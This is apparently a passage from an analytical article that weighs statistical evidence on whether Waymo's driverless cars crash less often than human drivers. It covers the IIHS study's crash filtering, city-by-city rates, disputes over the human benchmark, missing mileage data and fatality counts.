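| Prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
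| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues report the 10% and 90% cases. The last row shows that the reduction in driving comes from the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no road test, and one who is 90% sure needs only enough driving to gain another five percentage points of confidence. The 69 million miles figure therefore depends on a very strong prior belief that the vehicle would cause less than one death in 9 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief could come from simulation, or from verifying a simple backup system that stops the car without relying on machine learning. If that evidence is weak, the method requires more driving than the RAND calculation does. It also cannot support a claim that the vehicle is safer than the original goal, however long the test.

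The method would barely help the hypothetical team. If the team were 90% confident that its vehicle crashes one-hundredth as often as human drivers, 60 miles without a crash would raise its confidence that the vehicle crashes no more often than they do to 90.002%.

### The insurance institute's study

Since 2016, robotaxis have driven enough for researchers to measure some collision rates. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), they compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

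The difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Until 2025, federal rules made operators of automated vehicles report almost any contact, while human drivers often report nothing after a minor crash. The researchers narrowed down the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 as follows:

1. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. Excluding incidents off public roads, under manual control, without a real crash or without a usable description left 736.
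3. For each one, the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 and counted both.
4. Of those 159, 64 involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

The human baseline came from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years as Waymo's driving. It excluded freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate. Waymo's cars covered 50 million miles, and human drivers covered 222 billion.

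The result depends on the third step. If the researchers had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes that survived the second step, the rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human figure. But their judgement about which crashes to exclude would have to be badly wrong to reverse the conclusion, because the two rates would be equal only if 139 of the 308 crashes they set aside (45%) belonged in the count.

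Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their count is probably too high, which would bias the comparison against Waymo. The percentages don't clearly support this. Because the last group is so large, they imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, compared with the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would still leave its rate 64% below the human one.

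#### Differences between cities

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

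The intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rates as known. Two crashes in Austin provide almost no evidence about whether Waymo is better or worse than human drivers there.

The smaller difference in San Francisco comes mainly from the low human crash rate. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be the reason. Injury crashes make up 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco data but 29% in Phoenix, as would be expected if many minor San Francisco crashes are missing from police records. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

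The totals also combine types of crash with different results. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, though this figure is based on two crashes. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but the interval just includes no difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but with three crashes the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to 3.7 times the human rate.

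### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026:

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
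| An airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. The chance of seeing so few at that rate is negligible. If the benchmark is right, the 95% interval for the reduction in crashes is about 85% to 99%.

The estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while the rate from the IIHS data is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of the injury crashes that human drivers don't report. It also weights each part of the city by how much its own cars drive there, whereas Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark, but it would be 47% below the IIHS rate, or 64% below if that rate included the same allowance for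 unreported crashes.

Some adjustment for location is reasonable because robotaxis concentrate on busy districts. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* cites a study of one San Francisco fleet that, after its commercial launch, drove in areas where the human crash rate was over 30% above the county average. That difference explains only part of a fivefold gap between benchmarks. Much of the rest probably comes from comparing a dense city with a region that includes its suburbs. Waymo's crash rate is lower than either benchmark, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than its narrow intervals imply.

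### Which drivers and which miles?

Both comparisons use the average human driver, and the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues note that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a vehicle "safe". The comparisons can be used to estimate what happens when robotaxis replace typical driving, but not whether they drive as well as a careful person.

The average driver also has an older car, and Koopman objects in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that cars as new as Waymo's are much safer than the 12-year-old average. A study of liability insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), partly tests this objection. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and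 86% and 90% fewer than the latest human-driven models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference in claims, although it may have more effect on how badly a crash injures the people inside.

Professional drivers are another natural comparison. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* reports that researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans found Waymo's national rate of crashes with serious injury or death to be 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. Miller (2026) replies in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one of the three crashes behind this figure happened when a Tesla driver travelling at 98 mph hit a queue at a red light and pushed another car into an empty Waymo waiting there.

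Removing that crash would be fair only if the researchers also removed similar ones from the New York count. Three events are too few to support the conclusion anyway, because even if the New York rate were known exactly, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4. The researchers also compare driving in Phoenix and Los Angeles with driving in New York, and they acknowledge discrepancies in the city's data.

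Differences in road type are harder to account for. Henry Liu of Mcity says in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) that Waymo's miles, mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, are not comparable with ordinary driving. Excluding freeways from the human data partly answers this objection, but 48% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to show how much this difference affects the crash rates.

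Robotaxis also drive many miles with nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos had no occupants. Empty cars can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

Other problems don't show up in a crash rate. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University objects that the IIHS study leaves out unsafe behaviour that doesn't end in a collision, and events such as a traffic jam of robotaxis on the Fourth of July.

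### Missing mileage

All these rates are for one company. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, know of no other operator that has released both in usable form. The IIHS study counted 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed. Cruise's crash rate would equal the study's overall human rate if those cars had driven 10 million miles, and would be twice as high if they had driven 5 million.

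Some researchers measure exposure by counting one type of crash instead of miles driven. If a car's own technology doesn't affect how often others hit it from behind, the number of such crashes should rise in proportion to the miles it drives. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes an analysis of this kind for automated vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that the method suits these vehicles, because the software controls the whole drive and can influence every type of crash. If Waymo's cars really are hit from behind 40% less often per mile, as the IIHS figures suggest, the method would underestimate their mileage by 40% and make their other crash rates look two-thirds too high.

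Even for Waymo, outsiders depend on the mileage and crash descriptions the company supplies. Liu told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who sees no obvious gap in the data Waymo releases for its crash statistics but agrees that independent researchers should repeat more of the company's analyses. The IIHS study, published several months after Liu's comments, does some of this using its own classification of crashes.

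### Deaths

Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but the zero-event formula no longer applies. Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divides the miles by the deaths and gets a higher death rate than the national average of one per 80 million miles.

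That calculation has the same mismatch as comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. The national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash that one of its cars was in. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 1.6 for Waymo at the time. This reverses the order, but two events are too few to show which rate is higher. The lack of fatal crashes in the IIHS study's 50 million Waymo miles was also weak evidence, since a fleet with the human rate would have had a 33% chance of having none.

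Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. At that rate, the chance of two or fewer is 6%, so even if Waymo has had none since its first two, the difference is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If it has had a third, the chance of three or fewer is 15%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and counts them together with serious injuries instead.

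Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. That distance gives an 80% chance of confirming a fatality rate about 40% below the human rate, according to the RAND formula. Koopman also argues that companies should restart the mileage count after a major software update. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and a new version would take about 16 months to reach 275 million miles at that pace.
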